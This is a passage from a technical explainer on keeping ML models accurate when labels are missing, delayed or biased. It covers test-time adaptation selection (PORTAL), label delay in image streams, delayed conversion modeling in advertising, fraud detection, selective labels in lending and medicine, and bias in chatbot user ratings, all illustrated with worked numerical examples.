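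Entropy minimization can collapse in the same way. A model that assigns every case to one class with full confidence has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so rising confidence is not evidence that adaptation is working. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* warns that errors can accumulate as a model adapts by entropy minimization. A sudden concentration of predictions in one class is a useful warning sign, though real label shift can look similar.

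### Letting a few labels choose the adaptation

Active test-time adaptation uses a small number of labels to guide these updates. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses labels mainly to decide whether to deploy an adaptation. Its controller, PORTAL, picks either the unchanged model or one of the adapted versions for each batch.

They tested it with a network trained on photos and applied to PACS, a collection of photos, art, cartoons and sketches. The main adaptation recomputes the normalization statistics and averages predictions for each image and its mirror image. It worked well when the image styles were mixed or arrived one after another. When images arrived class by class, the results were as follows:

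| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always adapt | 22.58% |
| Never adapt | 50.88% |
| PORTAL | 51.28% |

In this test, PORTAL did almost no better than leaving the model alone. It was useful because it avoided a 28-point loss that the operator might not have foreseen.

PORTAL splits each batch into images it may have labeled and images on which it will deploy the chosen candidate. Every candidate makes its predictions before any label arrives, so one label shows which of them were right about that image. PORTAL also groups images by the pattern of predictions. For example, one group might contain all images that the unchanged model calls cats and the adapted one calls dogs. A candidate's estimated accuracy is

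Σ (share of the batch in group s) × (estimated chance that the candidate's answer in group s is right).

Suppose the two candidates disagree on 30% of images, all in this cat-or-dog group. PORTAL has ten of these images labeled: six are dogs, three are cats and one is a horse. If we ignore PORTAL's small allowance for prior uncertainty, the adapted model leads by 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3), or 9 percentage points. Labels for images on which all candidates agree can't affect the ranking.

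PORTAL stops requesting labels in two situations:

- **No rival can catch up.** If only two labels remain in the budget, the unchanged model can reach at most five correct answers in this group, against six for the adapted one.
- **The possible gain is too small.** For a rival that trails by d, with a standard deviation of s in the estimated gap, perfect information would improve expected accuracy by at most (√(d² + s²) − d)/2. With d = 4 points and s = 3 points, this is half a point. If a label costs more than that, PORTAL deploys the leader.

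On PACS, with four candidates, these rules used 140 labels per stream and reached 59.35% accuracy. Waiting for statistical confidence in the choice used 393 labels and reached 59.39%.

On distorted CIFAR images, PORTAL used 91.3% and 94.6% fewer labels than another selection method with about the same accuracy. But always adapting used no labels and was slightly more accurate.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Labels | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Labels |
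|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adapt | 79.65% | 0 | 54.32% | 0 |
| PORTAL | 79.26% | 612 | 53.87% | 382 |
| Selection by largest disagreement | 79.20% | 7,065 | 53.76% | 7,065 |

An operator who knows that an adaptation is reliable therefore doesn't need PORTAL. For everyone else, PORTAL protects against unreliable adaptation. It lowers the score by about 0.4 points here but prevents a 28-point loss when images arrive class by class.

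It remains hard to choose between candidates that perform similarly. In a separate test with two good candidates, 75 randomly sampled labels still left a 24% to 39% chance of picking the worse one. But when two candidates are that close, picking the worse one usually makes little difference to performance.

### Biased queries and old evidence

PORTAL assumes that the labeled images in each group are representative of the rest. If they aren't, more labels can make the choice worse. Suppose one candidate is better by Δ, but the way the operator selects images changes its apparent advantage by b. With m labels and a standard deviation of σ per comparison, the chance of choosing the worse candidate is

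Φ(−√m (Δ + b) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the table below, the better candidate leads by 2 points and σ is 0.5. The biased queries favor images on which it does unusually badly, so that it seems to trail by 3 points.

| Labels | Chance of a wrong choice, representative queries | Chance of a wrong choice, biased queries |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 62% |
| 100 | 34% | 73% |
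| 400 | 21% | 88% |
| 1,600 | 5% | 99% |

More labels reduce random error but don't reduce the bias, so the operator becomes more certain of the wrong answer. If the operator recorded each image's chance of selection, inverse-probability weighting can remove the bias.

Old labels cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated an abrupt concept drift that left all inputs and predictions unchanged but reversed which candidate was right. The old labels favored the previous choice so strongly that no number of new labels within PORTAL's labeling budget could overturn it. PORTAL therefore requested none, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Reducing the weight of old labels by 10% at each step brought accuracy back to 67.7%.

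Reserving some labels for regular checks and requesting more after a surprising result was more reliable. With up to 120 labels per stream, this method recovered from an abrupt change within ten batches in 92% of streams. It did so in 80% of streams when the change was gradual, and in 94% with up to 160 labels.

### Training on the same labels

The labels that PORTAL requests can also train a better model for later batches. On PACS, Zhang and colleagues used 393 labels per stream to train a small correction to the network's scores, although PORTAL needed only about 71 of them to choose between candidates. Accuracy rose from 59.7% with the fixed adaptation to 72.6%. Always using the newly trained candidate would have given 73.0%, so the gain came entirely from training on true labels. An operator who can get a few hundred labels promptly should probably train on them before trying more elaborate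 ways of adapting without labels.

An adaptation that improves accuracy on the current batch can reduce it on later ones. When Zhang and colleagues kept an update that had raised accuracy on the current batch by 0.23 points, accuracy on the next batch fell by 0.20 points. The operator can avoid this by using the adapted predictions for one batch and then restoring the earlier model.

If there are too few labels to retrain a large model, *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) suggests using them to train a second model that predicts where the first is likely to be wrong. The system then returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set tends to be larger when the original model is unreliable. A bank could leave the original model unchanged and send payments with more than one possible answer to an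 investigator.

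## Adapting when labels arrive late

When labels arrive d steps late, every label received in the first d steps after a change belongs to an example from before the change. Training on these labels can't adapt the model to the new data and may make it fit that data worse.

### Training on outdated labels

Suppose labels arrive 30 days late, and an operator retrains a model every morning on the latest 10 days of labeled cases. On day 0, concept drift reverses the correct answer for one kind of case.

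| Morning of day | Newest labeled cases are from | Share of training window from after the change | Model's answers on the changed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 days before the change | 0% | Wrong from now on |
| 15 | 15 days before the change | 0% | Wrong |
| 30 | Just before the change | 0% | Wrong |
| 35 | 5 days after the change | 50% | About to turn |
| 40 | 10 days after the change | 100% | Right |

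The first 30 updates do no extra harm if the model had already learned the old pattern perfectly, but if it was still learning, they make it more confident in answers that are now wrong. An operator who gets a label-free alarm on day 2 may respond by shortening the training window or raising the learning rate. Either would fit the model more closely to the newest labels, which all predate the change. Testing the updated model on the newest labels won't reveal the mistake, for the same reason.

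Oversampling rare cases can worsen the effects of late labels. *When Does Oversampling Help?* points out that artificial examples built from outdated rare cases may reinforce an outdated decision boundary.

Label delay does more harm when a change is temporary. Suppose a holiday sale changes the pattern for 20 days before the old pattern returns. Labels from the sale arrive between days 30 and 50 and make up most of the training window from day 35 to day 55. The model is therefore wrong during the sale and again for 20 days after it, or 40 days in total, compared with 20 if the operator had left the model alone.

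If labels arrive d days late and the model is retrained on a window of w days, it takes about d + w/2 days to adapt to a change and the same time to adapt back after the change ends. Retraining therefore beats doing nothing only if the change lasts longer than 2d + w days, which is 70 days here. With immediate labels, the limit would be 10 days.

### Four image streams with late labels

Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured the cost of delay on four streams of images:

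- CLOC has 39 million photos from 2007 to 2014, and the model predicts which of 712 places each one shows.
- CGLM has 430,000 photos of 10,788 landmarks.
- FMoW has satellite images from 2002 to 2017, which the model sorts by land use.
- Yearbook has 33,431 portraits from American high schools, taken between 1930 and 2013, which the model classifies as male or female.

At each time step, a small neural network predicts the labels of a new batch of 128 images (64 for CGLM). It then receives the labels of the batch from d steps earlier and makes a fixed number of training updates. The baseline, which uses only late labels, trains on the newest labeled batch and a random batch from a memory of up to about 524,000 labeled images. The table shows the baseline's average accuracy over the stream.

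| Stream | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 20.3% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| CGLM | 24.1% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| FMoW | 63.0% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Yearbook | 97.0% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 63.0% |

On CLOC, about half of the loss at a delay of 100 steps had already occurred at a delay of ten, and on CGLM more than four-fifths had. This early drop is surprisingly sharp, because CLOC covers about eight years in roughly 300,000 steps, so ten steps last a little over two hours on average, and places don't change their appearance that quickly. A likely explanation, which Csaba and colleagues mention, is that images of the same category arrive in bursts. With immediate labels, a model can do well by repeating the labels it has just received, much like the no-change classifier on electricity prices. A short delay removes this advantage even if the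 places themselves look the same.

The Yearbook figures need a different correction. A delay of 100 steps there covers 34 years, more than a third of the stream. The model starts untrained and can only guess until its first labels arrive. If its accuracy is 50% instead of 97% for a third of the stream, its average falls by about 16 points, nearly half of the 34-point loss. An operator who launches a trained model would avoid this part of the loss.

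Much of the remaining loss comes from real drift. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, many male students grew their hair long, and the accuracy of every model dropped. The model without a delay recovered quickly. The longer the delay, the later the others recovered.

More computation helped less when labels were late. In separate runs on CGLM, a delay of 100 lowered accuracy from 4.5% to 3.4% with one training update per step, and from 22.2% to 12.8% with 12 updates. On CLOC with the same delay, accuracy stayed between 9.3% and 9.6% however many updates the model made.

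### Training on images that have no labels yet

The images from the last d steps have no labels, but they resemble the next batch more closely than the labeled ones do. Csaba and colleagues tried three established ways of using these unlabeled images. Pseudo-labeling trains on the model's own predictions. Self-supervision trains the network on a task that needs no labels, typically recognizing two altered copies of an image as the same image. They applied the third method, test-time adaptation, to a temporary copy of the model just before each prediction.

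All methods had the same computing budget. An update with pseudo-labels or self-supervision costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, so these methods made half as many updates. At a delay of 100 steps, the results were as follows:

| Stream | Late labels only | Pseudo-labels | Self-supervision | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 11.7% | 11.5% | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| CGLM | 14.8% | 12.1% | 12.7% | 9.0% |
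| FMoW | 55.6% | 53.9% | 53.6% | 43.8% |
| Yearbook | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.8% |

On the first three streams, none of the methods did better than waiting for the labels, at this delay or at shorter ones. On Yearbook, they gained at most 3.8 points.

Test-time adaptation did worst on three streams. According to the preprint, this may be because the model was still learning and only a small batch from the newest distribution was available. These methods usually adapt a fully trained model to plenty of data from one new distribution.

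The result for self-supervision depends on the computing budget. In a further test on the first tenth of CLOC with a delay of ten steps, Csaba and colleagues gave self-supervision and training on late labels alone the same number of updates, regardless of how much computation each update took. With five updates per step, the best self-supervised method reached 9.6%, compared with 7.5% for late labels alone. Doubling the baseline's updates to ten, which made its computation about equal to that of the self-supervised method, gave 7.4%. On this part of the dataset, then, unlabeled images helped when extra training on old labels no longer did. The main results alone are therefore not a good reason for an operator with spare computing power to rule out self-supervision.

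### Choosing old cases that resemble the new ones

Csaba and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation, importance-weighted memory sampling. It uses the unlabeled images only to decide which old labeled images to train on.

1. The model predicts a label for every image in the newest batch.
2. For each new image, the method looks in the memory for labeled images whose true label matches that prediction.
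3. It compares the new image's internal features with the stored features of these images.
4. It picks one of them at random, with a probability proportional to its similarity.
5. The model trains on the chosen images and their true labels, in place of the newest labeled batch.

Suppose the model predicts that a new photo shows the Eiffel Tower, and the memory holds three photos of the tower whose similarities to the new one are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The method picks them with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. If many of today's photos show the tower at night, the model will train mostly on old night photos. Restricting the search to the predicted label raised accuracy on CGLM from 15.7% to 23.5%.

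The table shows the recovery ratio, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Stream | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| CGLM | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| FMoW | 140% | 67% | 45% |
| Yearbook | 2% | 3% | 5% |

A further experiment on CGLM, with labels delayed by ten steps, shows where the gain comes from. The baseline reached 14.8% accuracy. Replacing its newest labeled batch with a second random batch from memory raised accuracy to 18.4%, and replacing it with similar images raised it to 23.3%. Over 40% of the full improvement therefore came from no longer concentrating on the newest labels. This is good evidence that concentrating on the newest labels can reduce accuracy when they arrive late.

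The sampling method's recovery ratios may be high partly because the method is better in general, since on FMoW it beat the baseline that had no label delay. Running the sampling method with immediate labels would show whether this is true, but the comparison doesn't include such a run.

On Yearbook, the method had few similar labeled images to choose from. It had none while the memory was empty, and when long hair came into fashion, the memory contained few long-haired men. On CLOC, many photos, such as close-ups of flowers, contain no clue to where they were taken, so a similar old photo often comes from a different place.

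Like importance weighting, the method assumes that old labels are still correct for the cases they describe. If concept drift reverses the labels in one region, the method will pick old cases from that region and train the model on their outdated labels.

### Learning during the wait with two models

Wang, You and colleagues (2026) retested this sampling method in *DT-GOL*, using tabular data instead of images. The method made more errors than FOBOS, a standard online learning algorithm from 2009, on eight of 12 datasets. Its average error rate was still slightly lower, at about 37% compared with 39%, because FOBOS did very badly on two breast-cancer datasets. The method uses a neural network's features to judge similarity, so its success with images may not carry over to tabular data.

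Wang, You and colleagues' own method, DT-GOL, trains on pseudo-labels during the wait but keeps them away from the main model. It works as follows:

1. It converts every feature to a common scale and fills in missing values using the correlations between features.
2. It measures how crowded the area around each recent case is, and links the case to its nearest neighbor in a more crowded area. The links form paths that lead to the centers of clusters.
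3. It spreads the labels of labeled cases along these paths to the unlabeled ones. Each unlabeled case gets a soft label, which is a probability instead of a yes or no.
4. A persistent model trains only on true labels, as they arrive.
5. At each step, the method copies the persistent model, trains the copy on the soft labels from the waiting period, and combines the predictions of the two. It then discards the copy.

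Each soft label combines the current model's prediction, a typical soft label for the predicted class, and the average soft label of nearby cases, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined label is about 0.75 at the simplest setting, compared with a plain average of 0.73.

Discarding the copy prevents the self-reinforcing errors of ordinary self-training, because a wrong soft label can spoil one prediction but never affects the persistent model. On the ten real datasets, replacing the two models with one lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points, and removing the pseudo-labels lowered it by 2.3.

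DT-GOL had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, on 11 of the 12 datasets. Its error rate averaged about 29%, compared with 30% for OVFM, which makes no allowance for delay. Wang, You and colleagues don't report results with immediate labels, so the recovery ratio is unknown. Most of the real datasets are standard collections with no natural order in time, such as credit applications and medical records, so they are a weak test of a method for drifting streams.

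The more relevant test used SEA, a synthetic stream with an abrupt change, and measured accuracy between the change and the arrival of the first new labels. DT-GOL and OVFM both averaged 63.9%, but DT-GOL's accuracy fell by at most 12.7 points from its earlier level, compared with 21.3 for OVFM.

The method assumes that cases in the same cluster share a label and that a change in the labels shows up in the arrangement of the inputs. In the standard version of SEA, the labeling rule changes but the distribution of the inputs doesn't, so the clusters contain no information about the change. DT-GOL therefore can't learn the new rule early, and its smaller drop there probably comes from averaging several predictions, which makes its output steadier.

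### When a missing positive looks like a negative

So far, every label has had the same delay, but in advertising the delay depends on the outcome. A purchase produces a label as soon as it happens, while no event marks the decision not to buy. A model that counts every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a negative will wrongly learn that recent clicks rarely lead to sales.

Suppose a fraction p of clicks eventually lead to a purchase, and a fraction F(a) of those purchases have been reported by the time the click is a days old. As in the earlier relation between early and final rates, a share pF(a) of clicks then show a purchase. The other clicks, a fraction 1 − pF(a), look negative. Among them are the buyers who haven't bought yet, a fraction p(1 − F(a)) of all clicks. For a click with no purchase so far, the chance that one is still to come is therefore

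p(1 − F(a)) / (1 − pF(a)).

In this example, p is 10% and each age group contains 1,000 clicks.

| Age of click | F(a) | Purchases reported | Apparent rate | Buyers among the other clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 50 | 5% | 50 of 950 (5.3%) |
| 7 days | 0.8 | 80 | 8% | 20 of 920 (2.2%) |
| 30 days | 1 | 100 | 10% | 0 of 900 |

Dividing all 230 purchases by all 3,000 clicks gives a rate of 7.7%, which is too low. To correct it, the operator weights each click by F(a), the share of eventual purchases that have been recorded by age a. The weighted total is 500 + 800 + 1,000 = 2,300 clicks, so the corrected rate is 230 / 2,300 = 10%.

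Without the correction, the operator would undervalue new campaigns most. A campaign that started yesterday has only one-day-old clicks, so it would appear half as good as an equally successful old one.

The correction makes the estimate noisier when F(a) is small. With 50 reported purchases, random variation is about 14% of the estimate. After an hour, when perhaps only five have been reported, it is about 45%.

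### Models of the waiting time

In practice, p and F differ from click to click, so the operator has to learn both from the inputs x. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* introduced the standard approach, which trains one model for the chance of a purchase and another for the waiting time. A click with a reported purchase is evidence about both. A click of age a without one adds

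−log(1 − p(x) F(a|x))

to the training loss. If the click is very recent, F is near zero and so is this term, so the model practically ignores the click. If the click is old, F is near one and the term becomes the ordinary penalty for a negative case. The model moves smoothly from "too early to tell" to "no purchase".

Chapelle assumed that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If 80% of purchases came within a day, only about one in 600 would come after more than four days. Real delays are more spread out. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) reports that in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, most purchases and other conversions came within a day of the ad, but the rest were scattered over the full 12 days. It therefore sorts delays into four intervals, divided at one, four and eight days, instead of assuming a particular curve.

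It is also possible to do without a waiting-time model. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) tested Chapelle's loss function alongside four others, including one known as fake-negative calibration. This method enters every click as a negative right away and enters it a second time, as a positive, if a purchase follows. With 1,000 clicks and 100 buyers, the training data contain 1,100 records, of which 100 are positive. The model learns a rate b of 100/1,100, or 9.1%, and the true rate is

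b / (1 − b) = 0.091 / 0.909 = 10%.

This works as long as traffic is steady. Suppose half of all purchases come on the day of the click and half on the next day. If clicks rise from 1,000 one day to 2,000 the next, the second day's training data contain 2,000 negatives, 100 purchases from that day's clicks and 50 from the previous day's. The corrected rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, although customers behave as before.

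Changes in traffic also distort estimates of the waiting time. Suppose 80% of purchases come one day after the click and 20% come after seven days. If 100 eventual buyers click every day, the operator receives 80 one-day purchases and 20 seven-day purchases each day. If a promotion a week ago attracted 400 buyers instead of 100, today's purchases include 80 of each kind, and an estimate based on them would put the share of buyers who wait a week at 50% instead of 20%.

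Li and colleagues correct for this in TWICE, the model they tested at Kwai. For each past period, the system adds up the purchase probabilities it predicted at the time to get the expected number of buyers. Dividing today's purchases by these numbers restores the true shares of 80% (80/100) and 20% (80/400). The full method does this with a likelihood for each purchase, grouped by advertiser, device and similar features.

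TWICE trains its purchase model on each click once, an hour after the click, and its waiting-time model only on purchases as they arrive. If the two models shared training data, training could fit a lack of early purchases by adjusting whichever model was easier to change.

Li and colleagues compared TWICE with Chapelle's model and nine later ones. They scored each by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer. The first two rows below are the ends of the scale, and recovery is the share of the gap between them that each method closes.

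| Method | Criteo AUC | Recovery | Kwai AUC | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.8353 | 0% | 0.9076 | 0% |
| Final labels known at once | 0.8426 | 100% | 0.9226 | 100% |
| Chapelle's model | 0.8366 | 17.5% | 0.9090 | 9.3% |
| MISS, the best earlier method | 0.8395 | 57.2% | 0.9160 | 56.0% |
| TWICE | 0.8413 | 81.8% | 0.9185 | 72.7% |

The whole gap on Criteo is less than one point of AUC, so even a high recovery ratio means a small change in ranking. Small changes are still valuable at this scale. In the live test, TWICE raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% compared with a model that already corrected for delay. It also reduced the underprediction of conversions from 3.9% to 1%.

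All these methods except fake-negative calibration depend on the waiting time staying the same. Suppose an online shop introduces a faster checkout, and F(1) rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while p stays at 10%. The operator now sees 75 purchases after one day, divides by the old 0.5 and estimates a rate of 15%. The advertiser would bid 50% too much for each click. The operator can discover this after a week instead of 30 days by comparing how many purchases the same clicks had produced by day 1 and by day 7. If the ratio of day-1 to day-7 purchases has risen from its usual 0.5/0.8, customers are buying faster.

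Other outcomes need further corrections. Luo and colleagues address purchases that customers later return, which involve a second delay. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) addresses the value of the sales that follow a click, which a yes-or-no label can't represent.

A similar idea can help measure performance while labels are pending. Prati and de Faria count each waiting case as partly positive and partly negative, according to the model's calibrated probabilities, and replace this estimate with the true label when it arrives. On real data, this method recovered the true recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision. Its bias depends on how well the probabilities are calibrated, as with the confidence-based estimates discussed earlier.

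### Separate fraud models for fast and slow labels

A bank's fraud labels come at two speeds, fast for the alerts that investigators check and slow for all other payments.

Suppose the investigators at the bank in the running example check ten alerts a day and find an average of 0.8 frauds among them. Over the 120 days for which slow labels are still pending, they label 1,200 payments, about 96 of them fraudulent. The slow labels from the rest of the year cover 245,000 payments, about 245 of them fraudulent. If the bank trains one model on both sets, the investigators' fast labels make up only 0.5% of the data, although they are the only labels that show fraud from those 120 days.

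The two sets also cover different kinds of payments. About 8% of checked alerts are frauds, compared with 0.1% of all payments. A model can learn from the fast labels to distinguish frauds from genuine payments that look suspicious, and from the slow labels to distinguish frauds from ordinary payments.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) trained one model on investigators' labels and another on delayed labels, then combined their scores. On a large set of real card payments, this substantially increased the share of alerts that were real frauds. For example, if a payment follows a fraud pattern that appeared last month, the model trained on delayed labels might give it a score of 0.02 and the model trained on investigators' labels 0.60. The average of 0.31 is high enough to put the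 payment near the top of the day's list, whereas the delayed-label model alone might have missed it.

The fast model can only learn about frauds that raise an alert. If thieves find a method that neither model flags, the first labels will come from cardholders.

The bank can shorten that wait by using complaints before the 120 days are over. Suppose cardholders have reported 90% of frauds by day 30, which is plausible given that Nguyen and colleagues found most compromised cards blocked within ten days. Of the 30-day-old payments without a complaint, the earlier formula gives

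0.001 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.001 × 0.9),

or about one in 10,000, as hidden frauds. The bank could treat these payments as genuine for training and adapt three months sooner, at the cost of mislabeling one fraud in ten. For measuring recall it should still wait or apply the correction, since the missing frauds would otherwise make the figures wrong. Frauds that cardholders notice late, such as small repeated charges, may also differ from the rest, so the bank should estimate the reporting curve separately for each type of fraud.

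## When the system hides its own errors or relies on substitute labels

Lenders and hospitals act on their models' predictions, and those actions can prevent the label from existing or change what it will be. Waiting longer doesn't help in such cases. Operators of systems built on large language models can't quickly check many outputs against a true answer, so they rely on user ratings or another model's evaluation.

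### Selective labels in lending

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Outcomes observed under only one of the possible decisions are called selective labels. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem in 2017. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that employers face it too, because they observe job performance only for the people they hire.

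Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and rejects the 2,000 with the worst scores, about 30% of whom would default. The rejected applicants include 200 delivery drivers. Drivers' incomes then become steadier, and only 10% of them would default. The lender still rejects them all, so it gets no label that shows the improvement. Its error rate on the 8,000 accepted applicants doesn't change either.

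If the lender approves 1% of the rejected applicants at random, it gains 20 labels a month, about two of them for drivers, or about 24 drivers in a year. The chance of three or fewer defaults among those 24 is 4% if the drivers' default rate is still 30%, and 79% if it has fallen to 10%. A year of random approvals is therefore usually enough to detect the improvement, but the loans still have to mature, which takes another 12 to 36 months by Solozobov's figures. The lender therefore learns about the drivers two to four years after the change. If it checks ten such groups, it also has about a 35% chance of seeing a false improvement in at least one of them.

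The random approvals cost money. Suppose the lender earns $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $2,000 on a default. Twenty approvals a month at a 30% default rate lose about $5,000 a month, or $180,000 over three years. Lending to all 200 drivers at a 10% default rate would earn $50,000 a month, enough to recover those three years of losses in under four months. If no group has improved, the lender doesn't recover the money, but it has confirmed that its rejections were right.

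*JUBILEE* (2026) simulated exploration in debt collection. Randomizing 8% of decisions for nine months lowered the existing policy's expected score by about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision. The simulation did not measure the full effect on cash collected.

### Why more accepted loans don't help

Lenders have long tried to guess the missing labels for rejected applicants, a practice known as reject inference. Its simplest form is self-training, in which the model trains on its own guesses. The model would label many drivers as defaulters for the same outdated reasons that led the lender to reject them.

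Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested reject inference on consumer loans, including a rare set approved at random. They concluded that it can improve a scoring model only modestly. Correcting the model's evaluation was more useful, because testing on accepted applicants alone overstates performance. Using the corrected evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. But the correction relies on prior knowledge of how rejected applicants would behave, so it would miss the drivers' improvement until the lender updated that knowledge.

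Retraining only on accepted applicants can make a model much worse even if nothing in the world changes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, using an example that is easy to put in terms of lending. Every applicant would repay, and 90% are type A and 10% type B. The model has one parameter, θ, which can't be negative. It adds θ to type B's score and subtracts θ from type A's, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. If the lender could see whether every applicant would repay, the best θ would be zero, which treats both types alike. But if θ starts slightly above zero, the lender accepts only type B. Those applicants all repay, so retraining raises θ to the maximum allowed. If that maximum is 5, the model gives type A a 0.7% chance of repaying.

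The example is contrived, since this model can't give both types a high score, but any model trained this way lacks evidence that could correct its predictions for type A. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst case for rejected applicants, within a range of plausible repayment rates that the lender has to supply. There is a limit on how far the resulting model can be from one trained with full labels, and that limit shrinks as the range narrows. In a lending simulation, the method closely matched training with full labels.

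Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, derives such a range from a limit Γ on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same features. If the observed default rate is p, the hidden one lies between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

With p = 10% and Γ = 3, the range is 3.6% to 25%. More accepted loans give a better estimate of p but don't narrow the range, and the data can't show whether 3 was the right limit. The calculation also needs some observed cases for every kind of applicant. A lender with a strict cutoff has none for applicants below it, unless it approves some of them at random.

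How much the recovered labels help depends on which ones the operator recovers. In experiments on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some of the labels and then recovered about 16% of them. Recovering the labels that could most change the estimated risk removed a median of 61% of the remaining ambiguity about large losses, compared with 16% when labels were chosen at random. This calculation treats the contribution of the recovered labels as known exactly, which is optimistic with 20 labels a month. The approach applies to outcomes that already exist somewhere, such as in a patient's records at another hospital, and a lender might find similar records for rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere.

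### The apple-tasting problem

Theorists study selective labels as the apple-tasting problem. According to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the name comes from a toy example in which a learner at a packing plant can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out about the second. In lending, approving a loan corresponds to tasting an apple.

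Mistakes among the accepted cases are much easier to discover than mistakes among the rejected ones. If exactly one of many kinds of apple is rotten, a learner that tastes everything makes one mistake and then knows which kind to avoid. If exactly one kind is good, a learner with full labels could discard everything until a label revealed the good kind, again after one mistake. Under apple tasting, it has to eat rotten apples to look for the good ones. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the expected number of mistakes in this case grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of apples.

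A short calculation explains the square root. Suppose the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with probability p. Over T apples, this costs at most pT mistakes. If the learner wrongly believes that a good kind is rotten, it discards about 1/p of them before a taste corrects the belief, so M wrong beliefs cost about M/p. The total,

pT + M/p,

is smallest when p = √(M/T), which gives 2√(MT) mistakes. Raman and colleagues cite a bound of the same form, proved by Helmbold and colleagues. If a learner with full labels makes at most ten mistakes of each kind, the bound for 10,000 apples is about 640 mistakes instead of 20.

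The best exploration rate falls over time only if the right answers never change. If one new wrong belief arises in every 10,000 rejected applications, which for the lender would mean one every five months, the formula gives a constant rate of 1/√10,000, or 1%. A bad loan costs the lender four times as much as a missed good one, which halves the best rate to 0.5%. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that a single, immediate label reveals each change, whereas detecting the drivers' improvement took about 24 delayed labels. But they show that a lender in a changing market has to keep paying for exploration. If it stopped after a quiet year, it would have no way to notice the next change.

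*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that learners can also achieve mistake bounds of roughly this order without randomization. A random draw is still more useful to an operator because it allows inverse-probability weighting.

Lenders can also limit the cost of each label. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) cap both how often the lender approves applicants below its threshold and how far below it goes. They prove that this can remove the bias from estimates when scores follow a single-peaked distribution. If a group doesn't fit the assumed distribution, the lender would miss improvements below the lower limit. They also suggest small loans as a cheaper test. These labels are noisier and the lender learns more slowly from them, since someone who repays $200 may still default on $10,000.

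### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A medical warning can change the label instead of hiding it as a rejection does. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, doctors may treat the patient early and prevent the deterioration. The patient's record then makes the warning look wrong.

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and so would 40 of the others. Treating the flagged patients early prevents 40 of those 60 cases.

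| | Without treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 | 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 | 40 |
| Precision | 60% | 20% |
| Recall | 60% | 33% |

A more effective treatment makes the model look less precise, because flagged patients who recover are counted as false positives. If the hospital introduces the treatment halfway through a year, a test of the kind proposed in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* would find a large and statistically significant drop in precision, even though the model is as good as before. Retraining on these records would do more harm than the false alarm, because the new model would learn that patients with these symptoms usually recover and would stop flagging them. Those patients would then miss the treatment that had made them recover.

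The hospital can avoid part of the problem by recording who was treated and why. A test result from before the treatment, such as a blood sample that confirms an infection, is a better label than the final outcome. The hospital can also run the model silently for a few months before showing its warnings to doctors. This gives a clean baseline, but the baseline becomes outdated. Withholding a random 10% of warnings would keep the measurement current, but in this example about four more patients would deteriorate. That is hard to justify if the treatment is known to work.

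### User feedback on language models

Nobody can quickly check whether a chatbot's advice on a contract or a diet was right, so operators look at how users react, though most don't react. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, describe a simple way to bound a performance measure when labels are missing, by assuming first that every unlabeled case is a failure and then that every one is a success. If 2% of answers get a rating and 90% of those ratings are positive, the bounds on the success rate are 1.8% and 99.8%.

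Scoring only the rated answers gives a narrower estimate, but usually a biased one. If 90% of users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied and 4% of the dissatisfied leave a rating, only 69% of ratings are positive. If a redesigned button then doubles the share of satisfied users who leave a rating, the figure rises to 82% even though the answers haven't changed. The absence of a thumbs-down also doesn't confirm that an answer succeeded, just as a recent click without a purchase doesn't confirm that the sale is lost.

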